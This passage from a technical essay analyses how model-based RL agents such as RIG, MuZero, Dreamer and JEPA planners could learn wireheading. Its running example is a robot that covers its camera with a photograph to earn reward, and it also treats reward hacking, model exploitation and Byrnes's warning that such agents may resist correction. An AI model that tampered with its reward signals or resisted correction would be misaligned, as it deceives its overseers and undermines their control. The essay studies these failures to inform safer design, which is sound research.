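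Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed this kind of drift directly in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*. They studied agents in which one policy sets latent subgoals and another is rewarded, as in RIG, with the negative distance to them. They plotted the encodings of the same batch of maze states after 150,000 and 200,000 training steps, and many had moved. To reduce this, they penalized changes to encodings that already fit the training objective well. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports more stable encodings than this method achieved. *RAIL* (2026) still describes the same observation mapping to different latent vectors as its encoder trains, and adds a penalty on the resulting changes in the policy's outputs.

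Drift can also change what a stored goal means. In RIG's published pseudocode, the memory holds images but keeps goals as vectors. After a refit, the algorithm encodes the images again and compares them with goal vectors from the old encoder. Everitt and colleagues warn of this mismatch for belief-based rewards. Re-encoding the goal image would not fix it if the new encoder no longer distinguished full jugs from empty ones.

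RIG recomputes the rewards of stored steps with the current encoder, so training never credits an action for making a later encoder give higher rewards. The policy's influence on the encoder therefore does not alone create an incentive to corrupt it. In this respect, RIG resembles current-utility optimization. A planner would have that incentive if it predicted the refits and evaluated future outcomes with its future encoder. RIG's refitting is still not "uninfluenceable" in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues, since the robot's behavior helps shape its reward.

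### Whether freezing the encoder helps

An obvious response is to train the encoder once and then freeze it. Everitt and colleagues discuss a related remedy for learned reward functions, in which the agent maximizes the reward function that would have been learned if a fixed, safe policy had acted in its place. For an encoder, this would mean training only on images that such a policy would collect. The adaptation of RIG in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020) comes close to this, because it trains the VAE on a fixed dataset before reinforcement learning begins.

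Freezing the encoder stops the drift, so the goal vector keeps its meaning and nothing the robot does can change how the encoder represents the jug. But the reward is still a function of the image, so the photograph still returns 19 and the tap about 12. Freezing doesn't supply the separation, binding or action-aware inference that a single frame lacks.

Freezing the encoder can also cause reward errors, because an improving policy reaches situations that the initial images did not cover. Nair and colleagues refit the VAE for this reason. With a frozen encoder, a policy trained to maximize reward may find the unfamiliar situations where the reward is too high. Li and colleagues note that goal spaces fixed in advance are stable but need extra data or human knowledge. Training the encoder on a broad set of images, as was done for CLIP, can reduce the reward errors, but two identical images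 will still have the same encoding.

### Goal-conditioned learning since RIG

Some recent work, such as *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025), keeps RIG's basic design and tries to correct its tendency to generate goals that are physically implausible or out of reach. Many newer methods keep the learned goal vector and relabeling but no longer use distance between encodings as the reward. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) takes its goal vectors from a value function trained to estimate how many steps away a goal is. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents the goal as a mask over the target object. In its simulated experiments, the distance used for reward is calculated from the actual positions of the gripper and the object, so a picture could not produce a false reward. A real robot would need some other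 way to obtain those positions.

Much of this research is now offline, meaning the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act during training, so its policy cannot influence the data. The dataset can still contain a photograph, and if the states are images, relabeling would treat the photograph as a success, as in RIG.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much the quality of the goal vector matters in offline navigation. They replaced learned vectors with ones computed from exact distances in simulated mazes. This made no clear difference in six of nine comparisons, helped in two and hurt in one. In these tasks, the goal vector is only an input to the policy, and the reward depends on whether the agent has reached the goal state. Errors in the vector could matter more in RIG, because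 they are also errors in the reward.

*Attacca* (2026) reports that robot policies that follow visual goals now typically learn by behavior cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. Such a policy has no reward to inflate, and it would learn to put up a photograph of its target only if the demonstrations showed that. It could still mistake a photograph for the real target because behavior cloning, as *Attacca* notes, doesn't directly teach a policy whether the target is in view.

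## MuZero: latent states trained only to predict reward and value

RIG trains its encoder to redraw the camera image, so its latent state favours whatever takes up most of the picture. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that trains its world model's latent states only to predict rewards, values and good moves. Without knowing the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that had them built in, at chess, shogi and Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was about 20 times the human benchmark. MuZero plans entirely over latent states and scores its plans with numbers computed from them, so at first sight it is closer than RIG to an agent with a model-based utility.

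### Three networks and a search

MuZero trains three networks together:

- The representation network h turns past observations into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction network f estimates a policy and a value for each latent state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The value is the discounted return to expect from there on.

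The superscript k counts imagined steps. To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one latent state at a time. Each simulation starts at s⁰ and follows actions that have a high average return so far, or that the search has rarely tried and the policy p gives a high probability. At the edge of the tree, g adds a new latent state, f estimates its value, and the search updates the averages along the path. The search values a path of two imagined steps at r¹ + γr² + γ²v². After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero samples an action with probabilities based on how often the search tried each one.

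For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the recorded actions into g for five steps and compares the predictions with the record:

loss = Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent observed, z is an estimate of the return based on the rewards that followed, and π is the search's distribution over actions. The last term penalizes large network weights. The simplified training code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same three prediction terms. No term compares the latent state with an image. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the latent state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, and it need not match the true state of the environment.

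For the jug robot, u is the score that the outside program gives the camera image. Once the robot has tried the photograph, an accurately trained g predicts a reward of 1 for it. With the timings used for RIG, the search would give the photograph a return of 19 and the tap about 12. A plan's score is a function of the model's states, but training fits that function to the sensor's output, so it is a learned version of Everitt and Hutter's reward-maximizing utility. Binding therefore fails no matter how much information about the water the latent state contains, and a more accurate model only makes the robot choose the photograph more reliably.

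MuZero does better on fixed evaluation, because a single search scores every imagined future with the current networks. It also partly satisfies independent learning, because the loss penalizes a model that predicts more reward than the robot receives, so training doesn't favour a model in which every jug looks full. But the model has to be accurate only about reward, value and policy, and only on data that the robot's own policy collects.

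A designer could try to repair the binding by keeping MuZero's latent states and defining a new utility over them that depends on the water. This works only if the latent states still distinguish a full jug from a photograph of one.

### When a model is good enough for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model must get right if its only use is planning. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and any function v over states and computes

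T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

This is the immediate reward plus the discounted v of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions and their outcomes. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if the operator T̃_π computed from the model satisfies

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Applying the operator repeatedly turns any starting function into v_π, the policy's true value function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to drop the set V. A model is properly value equivalent if, for every policy π in Π, the policy's value according to the model, ṽ_π, equals v_π.

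If this holds for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The model can still be wrong about anything that affects no policy's value. In one experiment on a grid of four rooms, a properly value-equivalent model moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, but every policy still had the correct value. A policy is optimal with respect to the reward the agent receives, so if the scoring program rewards a photograph, planning with a perfect model of this kind is guaranteed to produce a policy that exploits the program.

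The 2021 paper connects this idea to MuZero through a simplified loss ℓ, which leaves out the policy term and uses squared errors for reward and value:

C · E[ℓ] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖²

The right-hand side measures how much v_π changes when the model's operator is applied K times, and it is zero when the model gives the policy its correct value. Because C is a positive constant, the right-hand side goes to zero as the loss does. The proof assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's, and that the largest value error is not much larger than the typical one.

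The result covers only the policy that collects the data, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by also training the model on the value functions of stored past policies, which gave a small but significant improvement on Atari.

### Merging a full jug with a photograph of one

Suppose the photograph sticks to the lens permanently and a full jug stays full. The states "jug full, lens clear" and "jug empty, lens covered" then both give a reward of 1 on every step, whatever the robot does. With a discount factor of 0.95, each has a value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 under every policy.

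A model can represent both situations with one latent state z, which gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself. Its value is also 20, since 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20. The model predicts the value of both situations exactly under every policy, but z does not show which situation the robot is in. Any utility function over latent states must therefore give both the same score, u(z). The photograph earns full utility if u(z) is 1, and the robot has no reason to fill the jug if u(z) is 0.

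Requiring value equivalence for a larger set of functions would rule this out. Let v be 1 when the jug is full and 0 when it is empty. The true Bellman update is 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 for the full jug and 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 1 for the covered empty one. A model with a single state for both computes the same update for each, so it must be wrong about at least one. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. When the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains, provided the space of models contains one.

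This is a good reply in principle, but someone has to supply the functions. Training on "the jug is full" requires knowing, for some recorded steps, whether the jug really was full. A function computed from the current camera image has the same value in both situations, so it can't distinguish them. The robot's record of its own actions is more useful because it shows whether the robot has raised the photograph. A designer who thought to check this could train the model to predict it, and the two situations would then need different latent states. The 2020 theory takes the true state as given, so it doesn't cover how to choose such functions for an agent that sees only images.

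MuZero's loss permits the merger but does not require it. The loss is just as low if h produces different vectors for the two situations and the other networks return the same predictions for both. Limited capacity and the penalty on large weights may favour merging, but a large network could easily keep a difference that doesn't affect its predictions. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that MuZero's latent spaces group states with similar values. In one of its test environments, MountainCar, states only a few steps apart also have similar values, so this grouping could reflect closeness in time as much as similarity in value.

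If the robot can take the photograph down, the two situations no longer have the same value under every policy. A policy that takes it down at once and then does nothing gets a return of 20 from the full jug and 0 from the empty one, so a model that predicts this policy's value correctly cannot merge the two situations. But the proven link to MuZero's loss covers only the policy that collects the data. A robot that has learned to get reward from the photograph will leave it up, so the proof does not show that training would keep the two situations separate.

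MuZero's limited input can also force h to map different situations to the same latent state. In Atari, h receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues include the actions because an action in Atari may have no visible effect, and the same information would help a robot take its own tampering into account. But MuZero computes s⁰ from this window alone at every real step. Once more than 32 frames have passed since the robot raised the photograph, its input can be identical to that of a robot looking at a real full jug. In that case, h has to return the same vector for both, as RIG's encoder does. A longer window would delay this but not prevent it.

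### How accurate MuZero's model is in practice

The theory describes a model that has reached its training objective. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close MuZero gets. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

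The model's predictions over short horizons were almost exact for the policy that had collected the training data, but the errors grew as the horizon lengthened to ten steps (five in Breakout). The model was not fully value equivalent even for its own policy. The experimenters then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, by how likely the policy was to choose it. Errors were larger for less likely sequences. Models saved early in training were also inaccurate for the same agent's later policies, with large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

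These errors limit what planning can discover. He and colleagues tested a "free search", in which the policy network no longer suggested actions and random rollouts in the model replaced the value network's estimates. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy network's suggestions restored, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. It brought no improvement in Breakout. The suggestions apparently help by keeping the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate.

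MuZero's model is weaker in some domains than in others. In Go, its search matched a search with the true rules even at 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds per move. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. He et al. studied three deterministic, fully observable tasks, and they caution that their conclusions may not carry over to systems trained with additional losses. None of the three tasks included a way to fool the agent's sensors, such as a photograph placed in front of a camera lens.

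Their results still suggest how the jug robot's model would change as the robot learned to tamper. Before the robot has ever touched the photograph, its model is unreliable about what would happen if it did, so planning may well miss the chance to tamper. A single exploratory action could end this protection, because the resulting reward enters the training data. Once the robot uses the photograph routinely, taking it down becomes the unlikely action. The model is then least reliable about the action that would expose the empty jug, so a designer could not count on it to predict the result.

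### Extra losses on future latents and images

Many successors to MuZero add a loss on the latent states themselves. EfficientZero, presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), averaged 1.9 times the human score on 26 Atari games after only two hours of play. It uses a consistency loss, which trains g to predict the latent state that h will compute from the next real observation. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, give a common form of such a loss, which for one step and in the notation used here is

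‖g(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖²

where g stands for only the predicted latent state, and training treats h(o′) as a fixed target.

The consistency loss adds content to the latent state, which now has to predict more than reward and value. But it does not by itself prevent the merger. If h maps both the full jug and the covered empty one to z, and g predicts that z leads to z, the loss is 0. The loss pushes the two apart only if the recorded data include steps on which the photograph comes down, because z would then have two different successors after the same action, and g could not predict both.

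Another common addition is a decoder like RIG's. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on two board games and three Atari games, adding a consistency loss for the Atari games. For positions from late in training, the decoder drew the stones in Go and Gomoku accurately. In Breakout it left out the ball, and in Ms. Pacman it blurred the ghosts, even though the decoder loss had 25 times the weight it had in the board games. The decoder had little effect on playing strength overall. In Breakout, for example, the average score was 359 with it and 383 without it.

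A good Breakout player has to track the ball, so the latent state probably contains information about it even though the ball is missing from the decoded image. The decoder may omit the ball because it covers so few pixels. A faulty image is therefore weak evidence that the latent state lacks something. Even an accurate image doesn't show what ordinary MuZero represents, because the decoder's loss shaped these latent states.

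In the jug example, a decoder can produce the correct image from the merged state because the image is the same in both situations, and only later images can differ. Guei and colleagues trained over five imagined steps, so in their set-up separate states would lower the decoder's loss only if the photograph came down within five steps. Neither addition therefore removes the need for data in which the agent undoes its own tampering.

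### What the latent states stand for

MuZero's latent states plausibly represent the world even without extra losses, because predicting reward and value can require information about the environment. Predicting who will win a game of Go is hard without keeping track of the stones. Likewise, a robot that predicts when an open tap will start to produce reward needs some internal quantity that rises with the water.

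But a latent state can have the right value without representing any possible situation. Suppose the tap fills the jug nine times out of ten. Let the latent state be a single number z, 1 for a full jug and 0 for an empty one, with value 20z². The expected value of opening the tap, ignoring the delay, is 0.9 × 20 = 18. A deterministic model can predict only one next state, so to get the value right it has to predict z ≈ 0.95, even though the jug is always either full or empty. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, there is a deterministic latent model that gets expected one-step values right even when the environment is random.

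A consistency loss would pull the same prediction towards the average latent state, 0.9, which has a value of only 16.2. The two losses agree in general only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant. Combining them can still work well in practice. Voelcker and colleagues found that a latent-prediction loss was necessary for more than trivial performance on simulated humanoid tasks.

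A model that samples possible outcomes could represent the uncertainty explicitly, as full with probability 0.9 and empty with probability 0.1. Voelcker and colleagues show that MuZero's value loss penalizes such a model for the spread of its predictions. Here the penalty is the variance of the value, 0.9 × 0.1 × 20² = 36, even though the probabilities are correct. The researchers propose subtracting an estimate of this variance during training. Without the correction, training favours a single intermediate state over separate full and empty states with the correct probabilities. The intermediate state is a poor basis for a utility meant to depend on the robot's belief about the water.

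What MuZero's latent states represent therefore depends on what causes the measured reward. Once the photograph goes up, the camera image still predicts the reward but the water no longer does, so training favours latent states that track the image. Training them to track the water would require a target that follows the water when the camera doesn't, such as the weight of the jug on some of the recorded steps.

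## Dreamer: policies trained inside a learned world model

MuZero's latent states need to keep only information that helps predict reward, value and good moves. The Dreamer family also trains its latent states to reconstruct the camera image, and computes each state partly from the previous one. Its policies then learn from experience simulated by the world model. A Dreamer agent is therefore closer to Hibbard's design than RIG or MuZero is, because it infers its state from a long history of actions and observations and scores simulated futures by that state. But the score comes from a network trained to predict the observed reward.

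### A state inferred from the past

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) traces the Dreamer family back to PlaNet, a 2019 system that planned with a recurrent latent model. The first Dreamer replaced the planning with a learned policy and value function. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version, DreamerV3. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

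DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, h and z:

- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) carries the past forward, including the last action a.
- zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ) adds what the new image x shows.
- ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ) is the model's guess at z before the image arrives.

From h and z together, a decoder redraws the image, a reward predictor estimates the reward, and another network estimates whether the episode continues.

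To train the policy, DreamerV3 starts from states it inferred from past recordings and lets the model run forward without images, for up to 16 steps. The policy picks the actions, ẑ replaces z, and the reward predictor supplies the rewards. A value network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the last imagined step. The training target blends the two kinds of estimate:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

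Here v is the critic's estimate, c is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, and λ sets how much the target relies on later imagined rewards. The discount factor γ is 0.997. When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples from the policy without planning ahead.

### Which gradients reach the model

Training lowers a network's loss by following gradients, which give the direction to move each parameter. DreamerV3's world model has one loss for errors in predicting the image, the reward and the end of the episode. A second loss moves the guess ẑ towards the encoder's z, and a third, with a tenth of the weight, makes z easier to guess. The policy's loss changes only the policy's parameters. So even if the robot could get a higher imagined return from a model in which every jug looked full, training the policy would not move the model that way.

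Reward shapes the latent state through prediction errors. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the gradients from predicting reward and value or those from reconstructing the image, and found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients.

The newest version, Dreamer 4, separates the stages further. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a network to compress video frames, then freeze it and train a transformer to predict the compressed frames from past frames and actions. Next, they add outputs for the policy and the reward, and continue training the transformer on video prediction, recorded actions and recorded rewards. In the last stage, they freeze the transformer and update only the policy and the value function, using imagined futures. They mention that updating the whole transformer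 helps slightly more, but requires keeping its original losses to preserve its existing abilities.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without interacting with the game during training. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%.

Two design choices guard against the model predicting success too often. The model predicts frames without access to the current task, so an instruction to fill a jug cannot make it predict a full one. Half of the training data consists of sequences in which the player achieved one of the tasks, and Hafner and colleagues leave these out of the video-prediction loss "to avoid optimistic generations". If a tap works nine times out of ten, a model trained on equal parts of ordinary and successful attempts would learn a success rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95.

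TD-MPC2, another widely used agent with a latent world model, has no decoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, classify it as an agent whose latent states depend on predicting reward and value as well as the next latent state. In their image-based tests, its encoder received three frames, so it would lose track of a photograph much sooner than MuZero does.

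### Dreamer and the five conditions

| Condition | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | possible, if the recordings show the photograph coming down | possible, but the memory is short |
| Binding | no, once the recordings include a rewarded photograph | undetermined, if the recordings contain no photographs |
| Action-aware inference | possible, because actions enter the state | possible, for as long as the action stays in memory |
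| Fixed evaluation | within one imagined future | throughout the last stage of training |
| Independent learning | the losses reward accuracy, but the policy collects the data | the losses reward accuracy, on data fixed in advance |

Dreamer improves on RIG most in action-aware inference, because the robot's own actions are an input to h. As with MuZero's extra losses, training does not encourage the model to retain information about the water level unless the recordings also show the photograph coming down.

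Memory and capacity limit this. Dreamer 4 keeps its imagined world consistent for only about 9.6 seconds, so a robot that put up the photograph a minute ago may no longer have a record of doing so. DreamerV3's recurrent state has no such cut-off, but it may drop small details. Burchi and Timofte found that DreamerV3's reconstructed images of the game Crafter left out diamonds and flying arrows. A compressed state could also lose the visible edge of a badly placed photograph. Burchi and Timofte's own model, EMERALD, keeps a grid of latent vectors instead of a single compressed one, and it was the first to beat human experts at Crafter within 10 million steps.

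Binding is a harder problem. DreamerV3 fits its reward predictor to the reward the agent observed, by minimizing −ln p(r | h, z). Once the recordings include a rewarded photograph, the learned reward, like MuZero's, follows the sensor's reading, however well the latent state represents the water. Training on imagined futures will then favour the photograph.

Until the robot uses the photograph, the predictor could learn either "the jug is full" or "the image shows a full jug", because both fit every recorded reward equally well, as the two reporters did in the diamond vault. The decoder may make the predictor more likely to learn the second, because it forces the latent state to contain whatever the camera shows.

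Dreamer 4's reward predictor stops changing once the policy starts to improve, so it may never learn to distinguish real events from observations that only look like them. The rewards in its Minecraft data came from event annotations supplied with the recordings. If those annotations follow what really happened, they reflect the events themselves rather than how they look on screen. But the predictor can still learn to reward the appearance if the data has no recordings in which the two differ.

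### Byrnes's argument that an agent may turn wireheading down

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to think the undecided case could turn out well. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers agents that learn a world model, a reward model and a value function, and use their predictions to choose actions. Such an agent cannot use the true reward function to evaluate a hypothetical plan. It can only use what it has learned, which attaches value to concepts in its world model, such as food or friendship. Byrnes calls these attachments desires.

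He describes learning as a simple-minded "demon" that edits the agent's desires whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it gives credit to whatever the agent was thinking about. The whole system is built to maximize reward, but the planning part pursues the agent's desires. A jug robot whose desire is attached to the water could therefore correctly predict that the photograph would bring a reward of 1 and still rate that plan as worthless because the jug would be empty.

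Byrnes doesn't claim that this will happen. A robot controlled by a reward button "might or might not" want to grab the button, he writes, and he names three considerations:

- *Timing.* If credit goes mainly to what comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to collect much of it.
- *"Finders keepers."* Once a desire predicts the reward accurately, no surprise remains and the editing stops. A child who has learned to want candy doesn't start wanting neural signals on learning that they predict the same reward.
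- *Priors.* The learning process may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts.

A numerical example illustrates the second consideration. Suppose the predicted reward is w₁ if the jug is full, plus w₂ if the image shows a full jug, and the robot has already learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. A full jug in plain view then brings exactly the predicted reward, so neither weight changes, and an imagined photograph of a full jug has a predicted reward of 0. If both weights had grown from zero at the same rate, each would have stopped at 0.5. The photograph's predicted reward would then be 0.5, still less than the 0.9 for a tap that works nine times out of ten.

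But this protection depends on the robot never having tried the photograph. If it puts one up by accident when w₂ is 0, it expects a reward of 0 and receives 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ rises to 0.1, and after ten such accidents in a row it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. An agent that foresees tampering and avoids it doesn't learn that tampering is rewarded. But DreamerV3's policy gets a bonus for varying its actions, which makes accidents more likely, and its reward predictor keeps learning from them.

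The argument also works better for a reward button than for a photograph. Timing makes a desire for the reward signal less likely, but not a desire for the camera image, because the image comes before the reward, as the water does. "Finders keepers" helps only if the water is the first of the two to predict the reward, and a prior for simple sensory functions would favour the image.

Byrnes also warns that an agent that judges the future by its present desires will by default try to stop the demon from editing them. The property that could make it refuse wireheading could therefore also make it resist correction. Everitt and colleagues found the same problem with their goal-protecting agents. Byrnes suggests locating "the reward signal itself" in the world model and fixing its desirability at neutral, but he leaves open how to find it. He also expects that an agent may come to want reward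 as one thing among many. Even that weak desire could lead the jug robot to put up the photograph once the jug is full and it has nothing left to do.

A commenter on the post objects that the usual analysis still applies to planning agents designed to maximize future reward. Dreamer partly fits that description. Its policy never uses the true reward function, but training moves the policy towards whatever the reward predictor scores highly.

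### When the model prefers the wrong policy

Suppose the reward predictor did follow the water. A policy trained in imagination could still fail, because the model may be wrong about what actions do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a definition of this failure, model exploitation, that depends only on how policies rank. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment T, and J_T′(π) its return in the model T′. The two are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

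J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Suppose the reward in the jug example is the true water level at the end. Opening the tap then yields 0.9, and covering the lens without opening the tap yields 0.05. If the learned model predicts that raising the photograph over the lens fills the jug, it assigns that policy a value of 1 and ranks it above opening the tap, even though it is worse in reality.

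Wireheading doesn't require any such error. New experience can correct a model that predicts the wrong images or rewards. But if the recorded reward is just the sensor's reading, a more accurate model only makes tampering more reliable, as it does for MuZero.

The paper's main theorem concerns policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On any such set, a model and an environment are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect the two returns. Suppose that raising the probability of opening the tap by one point adds 2 to the real return and 1 to the model's, while raising the probability of wiping the lens by one point adds 1 and 2. Raising the first probability by one point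 and lowering the second by one point then changes the real return by 2 − 1 = +1 and the model's by 1 − 2 = −1. The new policy's real return is higher than the old one's, but the model ranks it lower. If no small change to any policy moves the two returns in opposite directions, the two rankings must be the same everywhere.

Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out a reversal, because those sets also contain open subsets. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from the recorded players' behaviour doesn't rule one out either, although it keeps the policy closer to situations in the model's training data. The theorem shows only that a reversal exists. The reversal may be tiny and may never occur in training.

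In reward hacking, the transitions are right and the reward is wrong. For this case, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, every reward function on a finite list of policies has a substitute that ranks the policies differently without reversing any preference. The substitute may, for example, treat two policies as equal when the original prefers one. Their proof gradually changes the reward function towards its negative and stops when the first preference becomes a tie. The same argument does not carry over to a transition model, which has no negative because its entries are probabilities, and a policy's return is not a linear function of those entries.

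The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0, and the third earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the first policy is worth 10, the second 0, and the third between 0.5 and 9.5 whatever the transitions are. Every model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so the guarantee that a safe model with a different ranking exists fails here. For the same reason, a wrong model could not cause the agent to misrank these three policies. It remains an open question which finite lists of policies allow a safe model with a different ranking.

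### How far ahead an imperfect model can be trusted

Because tiny reversals may not matter, the paper also defines ε-exploitation, in which both differences in return must exceed ε. Here ε is an amount of return, unlike Everitt and Hutter's bound on how much tampering changes a utility. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action, measured as total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

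H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.909.

The worst case reaches this limit exactly. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its jug stays full. One grip is safe, and the other spills the jug for good with probability 0.01 per step. The model mistakes each grip for the other. At a horizon of 11, the safe grip is worth 11 and the risky one 10. The model swaps these values, so its estimate for each grip is off by exactly 1.

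Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 333 steps. Its imagined futures are much shorter, but the critic estimates the value of what comes after them. At this horizon the safe grip is worth 333 and the risky one about 77, so a model error of 1% could reverse the ranking of two options whose values differ by about 256. To rule out reversals when the difference is larger than 1, δ would have to be no more than about 0.000009.

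These figures describe the worst possible error. In the paper's two exploitable three-state examples, at γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The theory also assumes a finite number of fully observed states, which isn't true of a robot that has to infer the water level from a camera.

### High reward from an inaccurate model

A designer might take a robot's success as evidence that its model is sound. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this assumption with a measure they call latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start a model from a real situation, give it a recorded series of actions, and let it predict latent states without seeing any more images. They then compare the prediction after H steps with the latent state inferred from what the camera really showed:

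LRC(H) = R²(inferred latent state, predicted latent state)

A score of 100% means a perfect prediction, and 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a world model trained without reward, on three simple control tasks. On CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, DreamerV3's LRC after ten steps was 95% when it received the physical state directly and 64% when it received images. For TD-MPC2 the figures were 97% and 30%. Both systems could still earn high rewards from images. Giving TD-MPC2 the true velocities raised its LRC to 81% but hardly changed its reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for a poor model. The test used random actions, unlike those of the trained policies. This may explain some of the error but not all of it, because the versions that received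 the physical state did well on the same test.

A separate experiment without a learned model shows which errors reduce the reward. A planner chose the cart's actions by trying them in the true simulator, and the experimenters added noise at 15 levels to different parts of the process.

| What they corrupted | LRC | State recoverable by a nonlinear decoder | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| transitions, with the state given directly | fell | perfectly | fell along with LRC |
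| transitions, with the state scrambled by an invertible function | fell | perfectly | fell along with LRC |
| the encoder, with exact transitions | collapsed | still well | could stay high |

In the first two cases, a decoder would have found all the right information in the latent state while the planner was failing. In the third, the planner could do well even though the predicted and inferred states no longer matched. A planner that chooses a new action at every step can recover from many small errors in its starting point, which would explain this result. If a utility were defined on a water level predicted some way ahead, there would not be the same chance to correct errors.

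The models' latent states also captured properties that a single image doesn't show less accurately. When decoders recovered positions from these states, their errors were mostly 0 to 7% of those of a control trained on shuffled labels, but for velocities they were 3 to 22%. Velocity can at least be inferred from a few consecutive frames, whereas the water behind a photograph doesn't affect the images until the photograph is removed.

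LRC would not detect a model that gives a full jug and a photograph of one the same latent state, for the same reason that a consistency loss doesn't prevent this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also require that different states of the world have different latent states, and they use decoders to check for violations. For the jug robot, this check would need recordings with the lens covered and a separate measurement of the water.

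## JEPA planners: goals set in a world model trained without reward

Planners built on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) use a world model trained without any reward, so they have no reward predictor that learns to copy whatever the sensor reports, as Dreamer's does. The user supplies the goal after training, usually as a picture. Of the deep learning systems considered so far, these planners come closest to Hibbard's two steps, in which an agent first learns a model and then finds its goal in it. They avoid some of the ways training can corrupt a latent reward, but the robot with the photograph can still fool them.

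### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

A JEPA planner's world model has two networks. The encoder E turns an image o into a latent state z = E(o), and the predictor P forecasts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training reduces the squared distance between the forecast and the encoding of the image that really followed:

‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

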